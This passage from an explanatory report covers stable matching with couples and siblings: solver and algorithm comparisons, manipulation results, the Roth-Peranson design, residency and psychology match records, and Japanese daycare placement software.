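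Integer programming uses the inequalities, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Together, the inequalities require each pair of variables to add up to exactly 1, so the only solution is x = y = z = ½. Nguyen and Vohra's procedure rounds this arrangement of half-time jobs. Integer programming rules it out by requiring whole numbers.

The conditions follow the same pattern in larger markets. For each hospital on a single doctor's list, either the doctor must be matched to that hospital or a better one, or the hospital must be full of doctors it prefers. For each pair of hospitals on a couple's list, either the couple must be matched to that pair or a better one, or one of the two hospitals must be full of doctors it prefers to the partner applying there. Extra conditions cover couples who apply to the same hospital. Because the conditions refer to pairs, the computation keeps any link the couple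 reported between the two hospitals. An organization can also add its own rule as extra conditions, whereas a deferred-acceptance program might need to be redesigned.

### Solvers compared with faster methods

In *SAT is an Effective and Complete Method for Solving Stable Matching Problems*, Drummond, Perrault and Bacchus (2015) compared a satisfiability solver, an integer-programming solver and two methods based on deferred acceptance. They tested 50 random markets in each setting and limited each run to 90 minutes. One of the deferred acceptance methods was the program that Kojima and colleagues used in their simulations, which processes all couples together. It took about seven seconds even with 100,000 single doctors and 10,000 couples.

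| Single doctors and couples | Posts per hospital | Markets with a stable matching | Markets where the fast method found one | Satisfiability solver's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 20 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 1.4 seconds |
| 2,000 and 250 | 1 | 98% | 96% | 18 seconds |
| 20,000 and 2,000 | 1 | 92% | 90% | 16 minutes |
| 50,000 and 5,000 | 1 | 86–88% | 86% | Usually ran out of time |
| 250 and 20 | 5 to 9 | 96% | 94% | 13 seconds |
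| 1,000 and 100 | 5 to 9 | 96% | 84% | 2 minutes |
| 5,000 and 500 | 5 to 9 | 96% | 74% | 32 minutes |
| 10,000 and 1,000 | 5 to 9 | At least 76% | 76% | Always ran out of time |

With 50 markets per row, a difference of two percentage points represents a single market, so the small gaps in the first four rows mean little. The gaps for larger hospitals are more serious. With 5,000 single doctors, the fast method missed almost a quarter of the markets that had a stable matching. An assistant that used only this method would often tell people that it couldn't find a stable matching when one existed.

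The other deferred-acceptance method was a reconstruction of the Roth-Peranson algorithm, which the American clearinghouse uses. It found a stable matching in only 60% to 88% of the markets with one-post hospitals. Kojima and colleagues note that the complete algorithm, including how it gets out of cycles, isn't public. The reconstruction may therefore perform worse than the original.

Integer programming solved every market where each hospital had one post, with up to 20,000 single doctors, but more slowly than the satisfiability solver. When hospitals were larger, it solved only 8% of the markets with 500 single doctors and none with 1,000. This seems to reflect Drummond and colleagues' formulation more than a limit of integer programming. Wu and colleagues' newer integer programs took less than 14 seconds on average on markets with 500 doctors and 50 hospitals, even when every doctor was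 in a couple, although those markets had shorter lists and a common ranking.

The largest markets that the satisfiability solver could partly handle had 50,000 single doctors. The fast method found a stable matching in 86% of these markets, and the solver proved that none existed in another 12%, which left one market in 50 undecided. An assistant could therefore run the fast method first and call a solver if that fails.

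Drummond and colleagues also varied the share of doctors in couples, with 24,000 doctors and 20,000 hospitals with one post each. More than 80% of markets had a stable matching until more than 37% of doctors were in couples. When half the doctors were in couples, 56% of markets had a stable matching, but the fast method didn't find any of them, so judging by its failures would understate how often stable matchings exist.

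When the fast method and the solver both found a stable matching in a market with one-post hospitals, they found the same one 86.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, on average only 0.3% of single doctors and 1.1% of couples got different posts. But in one market, a couple did 19 places better on its list with the fast method, and in another, a couple did 14 places better with the solver. A solver stops at the first matching that meets its conditions, so an organization that wants applicants to do as well as possible has to add that goal.

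### Incentives to misreport

All these methods take the reported rankings as true. Even when everyone is single and doctors apply to hospitals, a hospital can sometimes gain by lying. In an example from the Simons Foundation article, Alice's first choice is Harvard and Barbara's is Stanford, but Harvard prefers Barbara and Stanford prefers Alice. If Harvard claims it will accept only Barbara, Alice has to apply to Stanford, where she displaces Barbara. Barbara then applies to Harvard, which gets the doctor it wanted.

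Harvard's lie works because the chain of displacements comes back to Harvard, but in a large market the chain will probably end at an empty post. In a 2010 working paper, Kojima and colleagues used this idea to show that honesty is an approximate equilibrium in sufficiently large markets with couples, under conditions like those of their existence theorem. This means that a participant can expect to gain very little by lying if everyone else is honest. Ashlagi and colleagues proved a similar result for sorted deferred acceptance, where the chance that a given doctor could gain from a lie goes to zero as the market grows, even if that doctor knows everyone's preferences.

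These results don't guarantee that honesty is always best. Perrault, Drummond and Bacchus (2016), in *Strategy-Proofness in the Stable Matching Problem with Couples*, proved that no procedure can give this guarantee to applicants if it returns a stable matching whenever one exists. Their proof uses one single doctor, two couples and five hospitals with one post each, here with names added:

| | Ranking |
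|---|---|
| Omar | A, B, C, D |
| Petra and Raj | Petra at B and Raj at E, then Petra at A and Raj at D |
| Tess and Yann | Tess at A and Yann at D, then Tess at C and Yann at E |
| A | Tess, Omar, Petra |
| B | Petra, Omar |
| C | Tess, Omar |
| D | Omar, Raj, Yann |
| E | Yann, Raj |

If everyone is honest, the only stable matching gives both couples their first choice and sends Omar to C, his third choice. If Omar instead reports the order B, D, C, A, he appears to prefer D to C. D prefers him to Yann, so Tess and Yann can no longer keep A and D, and they take C and E. Hospital E prefers Yann to Raj, so Petra and Raj lose their first choice and move to A and D. That leaves B free for Omar.

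The new matching is the only stable one for the reported rankings, so the lie succeeds under any procedure that finds stable matchings. Omar never works at D, but claiming to prefer it to C breaks up one couple's placement and then the other's. The new matching isn't stable under his real preferences, because he would rather be at A, and A prefers him to Petra.

A simpler lie is to cut a preference list short. Applicants can't gain this way if the procedure returns a stable matching that is at least as good for every applicant as any other stable matching. A solver can find such a matching, if one exists, by repeatedly looking for a different stable matching that leaves no applicant worse off. In simulated markets with random preferences, Perrault and colleagues found that such a matching existed 94% of the time when 10% of doctors were in couples, but only 70% of the time when 30% were.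 Without one, two couples may prefer different stable matchings, and either couple can force the one it prefers by listing only the positions it would get in that matching.

In the same simulations, the average number of stable outcomes open to each doctor fell towards one as markets grew, but the number of doctors with more than one didn't fall. An individual's chance of gaining by cutting a list short therefore becomes tiny, though a few people in each market may still gain this way. To find a lie like Omar's, an applicant needs to know a lot about other people's rankings. An assistant that collects everyone's rankings has this information, so if it also advises applicants on what to report, it could find lies that would help them and that they would never discover on their own.

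### Office calendars and markets full of groups

When an assistant schedules meetings for a dozen colleagues, hours take the place of hospitals. The theorems about large markets give little reason to expect a stable schedule here, because a week has few hours and the colleagues probably want many of the same ones. A meeting that loses its hour is therefore likely to displace another. Most requests also involve a group, whereas the theorems assume that linked applicants become a smaller share of the market as it grows.

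Empty hours help groups less than empty posts help single doctors. If six people are each free half the time, and their free hours are unrelated, all six are free together in one hour out of 64 on average, or less than one hour in a 40-hour week. There may therefore be no time to move a displaced meeting to, even though each calendar is half empty. The incentive results are also weaker, because colleagues often know one another's preferences and the chain of changes that follows a lie is more likely to affect the person who told it.

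If the organization has said whose meetings take priority, a solver can determine whether a stable schedule exists in a market this small, so the assistant doesn't need to rely on the odds.

Sometimes colleagues choose one another as well as their hours. In the roommates problem, members of a single group rank each other and must be divided into stable pairs. According to *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* (2026), such a division typically does not exist when the rankings are random. Nobody in this problem has a joint preference, so an assistant that assigns people to work in pairs can face instability even without couples.

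Estimates of the failure rate in large markets with many linked groups vary with the model. In Drummond and colleagues' experiment, 44% of markets had no stable matching when half of all doctors were in couples. In Perrault and colleagues' simulations, with 20,000 hospital programmes, the figure was more than 60%. These simulations cover only couples, and larger groups need more places to be free at the same time. A clearinghouse that serves mostly groups will therefore probably need its fallback rule often.

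## The record of the residency match and other job clearinghouses

Job clearinghouses have collected couples' preferences for decades, so there is a record of which difficulties arise in practice. The longest record comes from the American residency match, now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which places new doctors in hospital training programmes. Until 1983, couples had no way to list the pairs of jobs they wanted, and many left the match. Once the match accepted lists of pairs, computing a stable matching was far easier than expected from the worst-case theorems.

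### One list for each spouse

Hospitals and medical schools created the clearinghouse to end a race to hire interns. Roth recounts that by 1944 hospitals were appointing students two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a later date. Students then held offers in the hope of better ones, and hospitals wanted quicker answers. The official time for considering an offer fell from ten days in 1945 to none in 1949, when hospitals sent offers by telegram for delivery at 12:01 a.m. and no longer had to wait for a reply. Such a deadline is especially hard on a couple, because one partner may have to answer before the other has an offer.

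The clearinghouse replaced this scramble in the 1951–52 season. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a central office computed the matching. Participation was voluntary, and more than 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part in the first years.

Few graduates were married to each other then, since almost all of them were men. Women made up 8% of American medical graduates in 1967–68 and 21% ten years later, according to Kojima and colleagues. Under the clearinghouse's special procedure for couples, each spouse submitted a separate list and the couple named one spouse to have priority. During the 1970s a significant number of couples stayed out of the match and negotiated with hospitals directly. A hospital could hire a couple this way and still fill its other posts through the match. As early as 1973, one commentator partly blamed married couples for falling participation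 in the match.

The old form could record very little of what a couple might want. Suppose Dana is considering three hospitals and Eli is considering three others. Each could order their list in six ways, and either could have priority, so the form allowed 72 possible answers. But the couple could rank the nine possible pairs of hospitals in 362,880 ways. They could tell the match whose career came first, but not whether Dana would take a worse job to be near Eli.

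Anthony Elias and Ellen Elias proposed lists of pairs in 1980, and the clearinghouse first used them in the 1983 match. The match had 347 couples in 1987, 504 in 1996 and 1,258 in 2026. This growth suggests that couples find the lists usable, although much of it must reflect the rising number of women in medicine.

The clearinghouse also reported a stable matching every year from at least the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, including several years when couples were leaving because they and the hospitals could do better elsewhere. The early matchings were presumably stable only for the lists the clearinghouse had on file, which left out the couples' joint preferences.

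### What a couple can say on today's form

NRMP's *Couples in the Match* sets out the current rules. The partners submit lists of equal length, and the clearinghouse pairs their entries line by line. Dana's and Eli's first entries form their first-choice pair, their second entries form their second choice, and so on. Either partner can repeat a programme on as many lines as the couple needs. Any two applicants can link their lists if both agree, married or not.

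A partner can also enter a "No Match" code, which means that the couple would accept the other partner's job on that line even though this partner would have none. Suppose Dana and Eli are interested in two Boston hospitals, Back Bay and Fenway, and two in New York, Harlem and Chelsea. They might submit this list:

| Line | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back Bay | Fenway |
| 2 | Harlem | Chelsea |
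| 3 | Back Bay | No Match |
| 4 | No Match | Chelsea |

If they left out the last two lines, they would be asking for two jobs or none. The couple c1 and c2 from the earlier examples would submit a single line.

Lists of pairs can express preferences that no two individual lists can. CaRMS, the Canadian residency matching service, gives couples a sample list of ten pairs, in which the first partner's programmes are 1A to 1E and the second partner's are 2A to 2E. The fourth to seventh lines are:

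| Line | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1C | 2D |
| 5 | 1D | 2E |
| 6 | 1C | 2E |
| 7 | 1D | 2D |

The couple would rather have the second partner at 2D than at 2E if the first goes to 1C, but prefers 2E if the first goes to 1D. Because of this reversal, the couple isn't responsive. Perhaps 1C is near 2D and 1D is near 2E. The couple doesn't have to give a reason, because the order of the lines is enough to express the preference.

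If a couple gets none of its pairs, the NRMP leaves both partners unmatched and doesn't try them separately. Couples who want that fallback can use "No Match" codes to add what amount to individual lists below their pairs, according to the American Medical Association's guide *7 do’s and don’ts for creating your Couples Match rank-order list*. The Canadian service also lets partners continue with individual choices after their last pair.

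Each partner's list can have at most 300 lines. Partners with 17 programmes each can rank all 289 pairs, but with 18 each they would need 324 lines. The NRMP charges $30 for each programme beyond the first 20 on a partner's list, plus an extra fee for lists of 100 lines or more. Three friends who want to stay together can't link their lists.

Couples can also be separated for the first year of training. Some advanced programmes require a preliminary year elsewhere, and applicants rank programmes for that year on a supplemental list. The algorithm processes each partner's supplemental list separately, after it has placed the couple in a pair of main programmes. Dana and Eli could therefore get advanced posts in the same city but spend the preliminary year apart. Both partners must also be in the same match. If one applies in a specialty that runs its own match, as urology has done, neither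 clearinghouse can use the couple's ranking of pairs.

Programmes rank applicants one at a time. National Matching Services, which runs matches in several professions, tells applicants in *About Participating as a Couple* that a couple can get a pair of posts only if each partner can get their own post individually. A hospital willing to take a weaker candidate in order to get the stronger partner can express this only by ranking the weaker one higher, and that candidate might then displace another applicant even if the stronger partner goes elsewhere.

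### The redesign of the 1990s

Couples could now report their joint preferences by listing pairs of programmes, but in the mid-1990s applicants lost confidence in the algorithm that computed the match. It mainly had programmes propose to applicants. In a market of single applicants, this gives every programme its best stable result and every applicant their worst stable result. Student organisations wanted applicants to propose instead, and the dispute threatened participation in the match.

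The existing algorithm first ignored most of the market's complications. Programmes proposed, and couples held many offers at once. The algorithm then looked for the blocking groups this created and repaired them one by one. In 1995 Roth began studying alternatives, and he and Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services designed a new algorithm that the clearinghouse first used in 1998. Kojima and colleagues report that more than 40 clearinghouses have since used it.

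The Roth-Peranson algorithm builds up a matching by adding applicants in sequence:

1. Every post starts empty. Single applicants enter one at a time, and couples enter after them.
2. A new applicant applies down their list until they reach a programme that has an empty post or prefers them to someone it is holding. Anyone who loses a post this way then applies down their own list.
3. A couple applies for pairs of posts in order of preference and takes the first pair for which both programmes agree. It may displace two people at once, in which case one waits while the other applies.
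4. If one member of a couple loses a post, the algorithm withdraws the other from theirs and marks the vacated post for rechecking. The couple then applies down its list of pairs.
5. When nobody is waiting to apply, the algorithm rechecks a vacated post. Anyone who would rather have that post, and whom the programme would like to have, applies again from the top of their list.
6. When there are no waiting applicants and no posts to recheck, the matching is stable for everyone who has entered so far, and the next applicant enters.

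Step 5, which has no equivalent in ordinary deferred acceptance, gives another chance to any applicant whom a hospital rejected in favor of a partner who then withdrew.

Suppose Dana and Eli submit only the first two lines of their list, and two single doctors, Nora and Theo, are also applying. Each hospital has one post.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | Back Bay and Fenway, then Harlem and Chelsea |
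| Nora | Back Bay, then Fenway |
| Theo | Chelsea, then Fenway |
| Back Bay | Dana, Nora |
| Fenway | Nora, Theo, Eli |
| Harlem | Dana |
| Chelsea | Eli, Theo |

The algorithm then runs as follows:

| What happens | Back Bay | Fenway | Harlem | Chelsea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora enters and takes her first choice | Nora | | | |
| Theo enters and takes his first choice | Nora | | | Theo |
| Dana and Eli enter and take the Boston pair, displacing Nora | Dana | Eli | | Theo |
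| Nora displaces Eli at Fenway, so Dana withdraws from Back Bay | | Nora | | Theo |
| Dana and Eli take the New York pair, displacing Theo, whom Fenway rejects | | Nora | Dana | Eli |
| The algorithm rechecks Back Bay, and Nora moves there | Nora | | Dana | Eli |
| The algorithm rechecks Fenway, and Theo takes the post | Nora | Theo | Dana | Eli |

The result is stable. Dana and Eli still prefer the Boston pair, and Back Bay wants Dana, but Fenway prefers Theo to Eli.

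The last step depends on the order in which the algorithm considers people. Eli and Theo both want the vacancy at Fenway, and the algorithm tries Theo first because Fenway ranks him higher. If it tried Eli first, he and Dana would go back to Boston and displace Nora, who would displace Eli again, and the same moves would repeat forever. If Theo weren't in the market, the loop would be unavoidable because no stable matching would exist.

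The algorithm detects loops by logging who has left which post because of a withdrawal. If the same entries keep recurring, the algorithm is in a loop. But the log can't show whether another processing order would have worked or whether no stable matching exists. Random ordering would escape some loops, but the designers rejected it because they wanted anyone with the same lists to be able to reproduce the match exactly. Reproducibility is a sensible requirement for an AI system too, since people who lose out may want to check the result.

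Besides couples, the match has to handle doctors who need a first-year post to go with a second-year one, programmes that want only an even number of doctors, and programmes that pass their unfilled posts to another programme. Theorems about simpler markets didn't cover this combination, so the designers had to test the algorithm on real lists.

### Tests on past years' lists

The first tests used the lists that applicants and programmes had submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995. The designers changed the order in which single applicants and couples entered, and the order in which the algorithm considered applicants when it rechecked a post. Every version found a stable matching each year. The number of loops on the way varied widely, as these runs show:

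| Order of entry | Order when rechecking a post | Loops in 1993 | Loops in 1994 | Loops in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couples first | Programme's favourites first | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Couples mixed with singles | Programme's favourites first | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Couples last | Programme's favourites first | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Couples mixed with singles | Programme's favourites last | 17 | 148 | 62 |
| Couples last | Programme's favourites last | 2 | 0 | 0 |

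The designers chose to add couples last because it produced the fewest loops. The order made little difference to who got which post, though adding couples last might seem to put them at a disadvantage. In two-thirds of the tests, everyone got the same post as in the version the designers used for comparison, and in most of the others only two applicants were affected. In the largest change, which involved 12 people out of more than 22,000, one couple got a worse pair of posts, which set off a chain of moves that left nine other applicants better off and one worse off.

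An arbitrary choice in the software determined where that couple would live. The designers treated such effects as harmless because they were rare and didn't favour any group, which is reasonable for a clearinghouse with thousands of applicants. But in a small office, they might affect the same few people every week.

The designers then compared the new algorithm with the old one on five years of lists. They also estimated how many applicants could have gained under each algorithm by leaving out the bottom part of their list:

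| Year | Applicants | Got a different result | Preferred the new result | Could gain by cutting list, old algorithm | Could gain by cutting list, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | At most 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | At most 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | At most 13 | At most 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | At most 16 | At most 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | At most 11 | At most 9 |

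Over the five years, the choice of algorithm affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants, or roughly one in 1,200. Of these, 65 preferred the new result and 26 the old one. In a market of single applicants, nobody could have preferred the old result. Two people would have gained or lost a job altogether, which also couldn't happen without couples and the other complications. The effects that theorists had warned about therefore occur in real markets, but very rarely.

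The dispute continued even though the numbers were small, because the change could matter a great deal to the people concerned. A programme may see little difference between its seventh and seventeenth choices, but a doctor certainly cares whether the job is in Seattle or Miami. The NRMP's board adopted the new algorithm unanimously.

Rerunning the match separately for every applicant would have taken too long, so the designers estimated the room for manipulation another way. They cut everyone's list just above the programme that person had got, and ran the match again. They then restored the full lists of those who hadn't gained, and repeated the process until everyone with a shortened list was better off. For the new algorithm in 1995, this reduced the number of applicants who might gain by shortening their lists from 18,170 to two. Even those two may have gained only because of each other's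 shortened lists, so the figures are upper limits.

This test covers only lies that shorten a list. Omar, in the earlier example with two couples and five hospitals, gained by moving a hospital up his list and couldn't have gained by shortening it. His lie relied on a hospital he ranked below the one he would have got by being honest, and the designers had some evidence that such lies rarely work. When they deleted everything below the programme that each applicant had got, the results changed for only four applicants out of more than 60,000, which suggests that what people say about their lower choices seldom affects the match.

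Programmes had slightly more scope to gain by misreporting. In 1995 at most 36 of about 3,700 could have gained under the new algorithm by shortening their lists, and closer analysis reduced the estimate to 22. Fewer than 1% could have got better doctors by hiding some of their posts.

All these tests assumed that the submitted lists showed applicants' true preferences, but applicants might already have been manipulating their lists. To check, the designers simulated markets without couples, in which they knew everyone's real preferences. When more than 10,000 applicants each listed 15 programmes at random, fewer than 0.1% got a different result depending on which side proposed. This matches the real data. When 1,000 applicants each listed every programme, the share was over 90%.

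The choice of algorithm matters so little in the residency match partly because doctors can attend only a limited number of interviews. If AI agents made it easy for every programme to consider every applicant, which side proposes could affect many more people. But the simulated preferences were unrelated to one another, whereas real applicants tend to agree about which programmes are good, and this agreement reduces the number of people affected.

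### The psychologists' match

Under rules that lasted until the late 1990s, American psychology internship programmes made their offers by telephone within a few hours on a single day in February. One partner in a couple might have to accept or refuse an offer at once, without knowing what the other would be offered. When the Association of Psychology Postdoctoral and Internship Centers (APPIC) was considering a clearinghouse, a major question was whether it could handle couples. The association adopted one in 1999 that let couples rank pairs of internships and used an algorithm based on Roth and Peranson's.

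With the association's permission, National Matching Services gave Kojima and colleagues the lists from the first nine years. An average year had 3,010 single applicants and 19 couples, so couples made up about 1% of applicants. Partners counted as a couple only if both were applying for psychology internships in the same year.

Single applicants ranked seven or eight programmes on average. Couples ranked an average of 81 pairs, but each partner's half of the list included only about ten different programmes. Ten programmes each would make 100 possible pairs, so the average couple ranked most of them. That is a lot of work, though far less than if couples had to consider all 1,094 programmes.

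As the section on guaranteed stability mentioned, 73% of the pairs on an average couple's list put both partners in the same region. Each region covered all the American postal codes that start with the same digit, or the whole of Canada, so California and Washington State were in the same one. Partners in the same region could therefore be a thousand miles apart, and partners in different regions might be a short drive across a state line from each other. The data show that couples cared about geography, but don't show how close together they wanted to be.

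Kojima and colleagues found a stable matching in all nine years, using a variant of the Roth-Peranson algorithm. They also tested the simpler procedure from their large-market proof, which in this test failed only if someone displaced a member of a couple that already had a pair of posts. They tried 1,000 orders of couples for each year, but the procedure succeeded in only six of the nine. An assistant that used only this procedure would have reported a failure in the other three years, although a stable matching existed.

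They also measured how couples affected everyone else, by removing all the couples from the market and computing the matching again. With the couples present, an average of 63 single applicants a year got a less preferred programme, which is 2% of single applicants, or about three for each couple. But this comparison overstates the effect of accommodating couples' joint preferences, since any 38 additional applicants would have taken posts that someone else wanted. To isolate that effect, one would have to keep the same 38 people in the market and treat them as single.

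Nine successful years are encouraging, but matching is easier with only 19 couples among 3,000 applicants. The residency match is a harder test because couples have made up 3% to 5% of its applicants. Kojima and colleagues had to guess how programmes compared groups of interns, because programmes had ranked only individuals. These guesses probably had little effect, as more than three-quarters of programmes had three places or fewer.

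### The 2026 results

According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 1,258 couples took part in the 2026 residency match, one fewer than the year before, and their match rate was 93.0%. The rate for final-year students at American medical schools that award the MD degree was 93.5%. People in couples made up about 5% of the 48,050 applicants who submitted lists.

The official match rate for couples, 93.2% in 2025, counts individual partners. Med School Insiders' *Residency Couples Match*, a commercial guide that quotes NRMP data, reports that of 1,259 couples that year, 1,122 got two posts, 102 got one and 35 got none. The rate comes from dividing the 2,346 posts by the 2,518 people. Both partners were placed in 89.1% of couples.

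If the 2026 rate is calculated the same way, about 176 partners had no post. They could have come from as many as 176 couples, or as few as 88 if both partners in each couple went without. Between 86% and 93% of couples therefore got two posts, and the figure was probably close to 89% again.

The 102 couples in which only one partner got a post in 2025 had presumably listed that outcome, because the algorithm leaves one partner unmatched only if the couple has listed such a pair. Some of them may have been disappointed, but the clearinghouse followed their instructions, so an evaluator would be wrong to count every such couple as a failure.

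Applying as a couple doesn't seem to make ending up without a post much more likely. If two unrelated applicants each had a 93.5% chance of a post, both would get one 87% of the time, slightly less often than couples did in 2025. The comparison is rough because couples include graduates of other kinds of medical school. Applicants who expect to struggle may also choose not to link their lists, and couples may protect themselves by listing more programmes.

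The match rate doesn't measure how much couples gave up to stay together. It would be 93.0% whether every successful couple got its first choice or its two-hundredth. It also excludes couples who never linked their lists, perhaps because the partners were in different matches.

The psychology match publishes more detail. Keilin (2026), in *2026 APPIC Match*, reports that 16 couples took part in the main round and that all 32 partners got internships. Four couples were placed in the same city, another four less than 50 miles apart, three 150 to 500 miles apart, two 500 to 1,000 miles apart, and three more than 1,000 miles apart. Half the couples were therefore too far apart to share a home easily.

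Of the 16 couples, one got its first-choice pair of places, three got their fourth choice and five got their ninth. Three more got a pair they had ranked between 11th and 15th, and the other four got one ranked between 21st and 50th. This means 6% of couples got one of their top three choices, compared with 81% of the single applicants who found a place. Keilin warns against concluding that single applicants do better, since couples' lists can be very long. Seven of the couples ranked more than 100 pairs.

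Ranks on a couple's joint list aren't comparable with ranks on an individual list, because pairing each partner's top three programmes with the other's gives nine combinations. A couple that ranked those nine pairs first and got the ninth would have placed both partners in their individual top three, yet the statistics would record a ninth choice. Nine of the 16 couples got their ninth choice or better. But couples who care about living together may prefer two mediocre programmes near each other to two excellent ones far apart, so a high place on the joint list doesn't guarantee that either partner got a programme they would have chosen alone.

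Distance is equally hard to interpret. Keilin points out that some couples may have given a high rank to programmes hundreds or even thousands of miles apart. The published figures list distances and ranks separately, so readers can't tell how highly the three couples matched more than 1,000 miles apart had ranked that result. A clearinghouse could show this by publishing each couple's distance and rank together, although with only 16 couples it might be easy to work out who they were.

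## The record of daycare placement for siblings in Japan

Japanese cities handle linked applications on a larger scale than the psychology match does. Parents apply for daycare through their municipality, which assigns all the children in a single process, and about a fifth of applicants have a sibling in the same market. Where software computes the placements, this is the closest existing example of one automated system serving many families with joint preferences.

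Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *保育所等の入所にかかる利用調整に関する調査研究* (2025), a survey of 1,377 municipalities, found that 10.3% used software or AI to assign children to centres, compared with 51.8% of those with at least 200,000 residents. One municipality explained that families applying for several children set such varied conditions that staff have to make adjustments by hand.

### Places by priority score

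Each municipality gives every child a priority score, based mainly on how much the family needs care. In Koriyama, a city of about 328,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, each parent who works at least 140 hours a month adds 200 points. Care by a parent on childcare leave adds 30, so many families tie at 430 points. Working hours, single parenthood and similar criteria break ties. Koriyama City's *きょうだいが同じ保育所に通いやすくなるよう基準を改正します* (2023), a press release about siblings, explains that when a centre has more applicants than places, the children with the highest scores get in. A child who can't get into any centre on their list goes without a place.

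Daycare centres have separate places for each age group. In 2021, Shibuya, a ward of Tokyo, had 569 applicants for 509 baby places, but only 37 applicants for 268 places for four-year-olds. Whether a family can get a baby and a four-year-old into the same centre therefore depends mostly on whether the baby gets a place there.

A family that requires the same centre for two children is less likely to get places, even if both children have good scores. If each child had a 70% chance of a place at a centre, and the two chances were independent, both would get in only 49% of the time. *「AIと経済学でもっとよくなる保育政策」について* (Moriwaki, 2026) reports that, in Koriyama's records, siblings who asked for the same centre got places less often than single applicants with equal scores. A system can therefore record a joint preference correctly and still satisfy it less often than an individual one.

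### Tests in three municipalities

In *Daycare Matching in Japan* (2023), Sun, Takenami and colleagues designed a system in which families rank combinations of centres. A family can choose a standard condition, such as one centre for all its children, and the system then builds the ranking from the children's individual lists. If no standard condition fits, the family writes out its own ranking, which the researchers describe as common. A constraint solver looks for a stable matching that assigns as many children as possible and leaves no family worse off than with the places it already has.

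Researchers tested the design on past applications from Shibuya, Tama in western Tokyo, and Moriguchi near Osaka. About 15% of the children had siblings who were also applying.

| Data set | Children | Families with siblings | Placed by the existing method | Placed by the solver | Blocking groups under the existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tama 2021 | 635 | 45 | 558 | 560 | 42 |
| Tama 2022 | 550 | 44 | 464 | 464 | 2 |
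| Shibuya 2021 | 1,589 | 126 | 1,307 | 1,307 | 0 |
| Shibuya 2022 | 1,372 | 104 | 1,087 | 1,087 | 0 |
| Moriguchi 2021 | 915 | 68 | 669 | 680 | 116 |

The solver found a stable matching every time, in two seconds or less. In Tama and Moriguchi, several officials had spent one or two weeks working out the placements by hand. Moriguchi's officials had left at least one family worse off than before it applied. Some of the blocking groups in the officials' placements may have had good explanations, since officials can know things about a child that aren't in the data. In Shibuya, commercial software had already produced the same placements as the solver. Tama had bought that software too, but it did worse than the officials there, and the city chose the new design.

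Some families' rankings were too long to write by hand. One ranking in Tama had 1,088 combinations, the number software would generate for three children with lists of eight, ten and ten centres if any of them could also go without a place. Rankings for families with siblings averaged 38 combinations in Tama that year but only five in Moriguchi.

The stability requirement limited how many children the solver could place. When the researchers allowed blocking groups that involved families with siblings, the solver placed 1,339 children in the Shibuya data for 2021, 32 more than before, but the result contained 311 blocking groups. When they allowed all blocking groups, it placed 1,464 children and the result contained 2,481 blocking groups. A city that asked an AI system only to place as many children as possible could therefore place more children but pass over families with a stronger claim.

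Five successes don't guarantee another, because siblings can force a choice between fairness and waste, as Aziz and colleagues showed. But the successes probably weren't luck. Sun, Yokoyama and Yokoo, in *Probabilistic Analysis of Stable Matching in Large Markets with Siblings*, point out that siblings make up about 20% of applicants in these markets, which is a share the earlier large-market theorems don't cover. They attribute the successes to the similarity of the centres' priorities. It also helps that siblings usually have the same priority score, so fewer other children rank between them.

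### One family's application in Koriyama

Koriyama has used a system called ChilmAI since 2025. The supplier is CyberAgent, an internet company whose researchers also wrote most of the 2023 paper. ChilmAI uses a later algorithm by Sun, Yamada and colleagues. They tested it against the leading commercial software in *Stable Matchings in Practice* (2024), and it placed more children and left fewer blocking groups.

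Suppose the Ito family applies for Emi, who is three, and her brother Jun, who is one. The parents list up to ten centres for each child. They then answer whether the children must attend the same centre and whether one child can take a place if the other doesn't get one. *Daycare Matching with Siblings*, by Kan Kuno, Daisuke Moriwaki and Yoshihiro Takenami, describes how ChilmAI turns these answers into a ranking of combinations.

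Suppose the Itos list centre A first and centre B second for both their children, Emi and Jun. In the table, AB means Emi at A and Jun at B, and a dash means a child gets no new place. The family refuses any combination that isn't in its row.

| Same centre required? | Both places required? | Ranking that ChilmAI constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | AA, BB |
| Yes | No | AA, BB, A–, –A, B–, –B |
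| No | Yes | AA, BB, AB, BA |
| No | No | AA, BB, AB, BA, A–, –A, B–, –B |

The two questions capture the most important part of the link between siblings' applications. If a family answers yes to both, either all its children get places at the same centre or none of them gets a place. In 2025, 54.2% of children applying together with a sibling came from such families. Another 19.1% had parents who required one centre but would accept a place for only one child, so the parents of 73.3% required a single centre. Only 16.2% had parents who set neither condition.

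### Comparisons that the software fills in

The form doesn't ask the Itos whether they would rather have Emi at A and Jun at B, or both at B. If they allow separate centres, ChilmAI still ranks BB above AB. It sorts the acceptable combinations by four rules, using each one only to break ties left by the rules before it:

1. More children with places is better.
2. More children at the same centre is better.
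3. A lower product of the centres' positions on the children's lists is better.
4. A better position on the older child's list is better, then on the younger child's.

These defaults are sensible, but they can override what a family writes. Suppose Jun's parents think B would suit him better and reverse his list. The order of the four combinations in which both children get places stays the same, because the second rule puts AA and BB ahead of AB and BA, and the fourth then favours Emi's first choice.

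More oddly, multiplying positions can rank a natural compromise last. Suppose the parents require the same centre for both children, and list A, B and C for Emi but C, B and A for Jun. Centre B is second on both lists, so its product is 2 × 2 = 4, while A and C each score 1 × 3 = 3. ChilmAI therefore ranks B last. Parents who want one centre probably tend to give their children similar lists, which would make this rare.

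Parents cannot state other preferences on the form. Those who allow separate centres must accept every pair from the children's lists, even if two centres are on the same street and a third is across the city. If parents accept a place for only one child, the software treats two places as always better, even if both children would have to go to a centre the parents like much less. These parents may also need the one place for the younger child, because the older one could go to a kindergarten, but when the lists are identical, ChilmAI ranks a place for the older child first.

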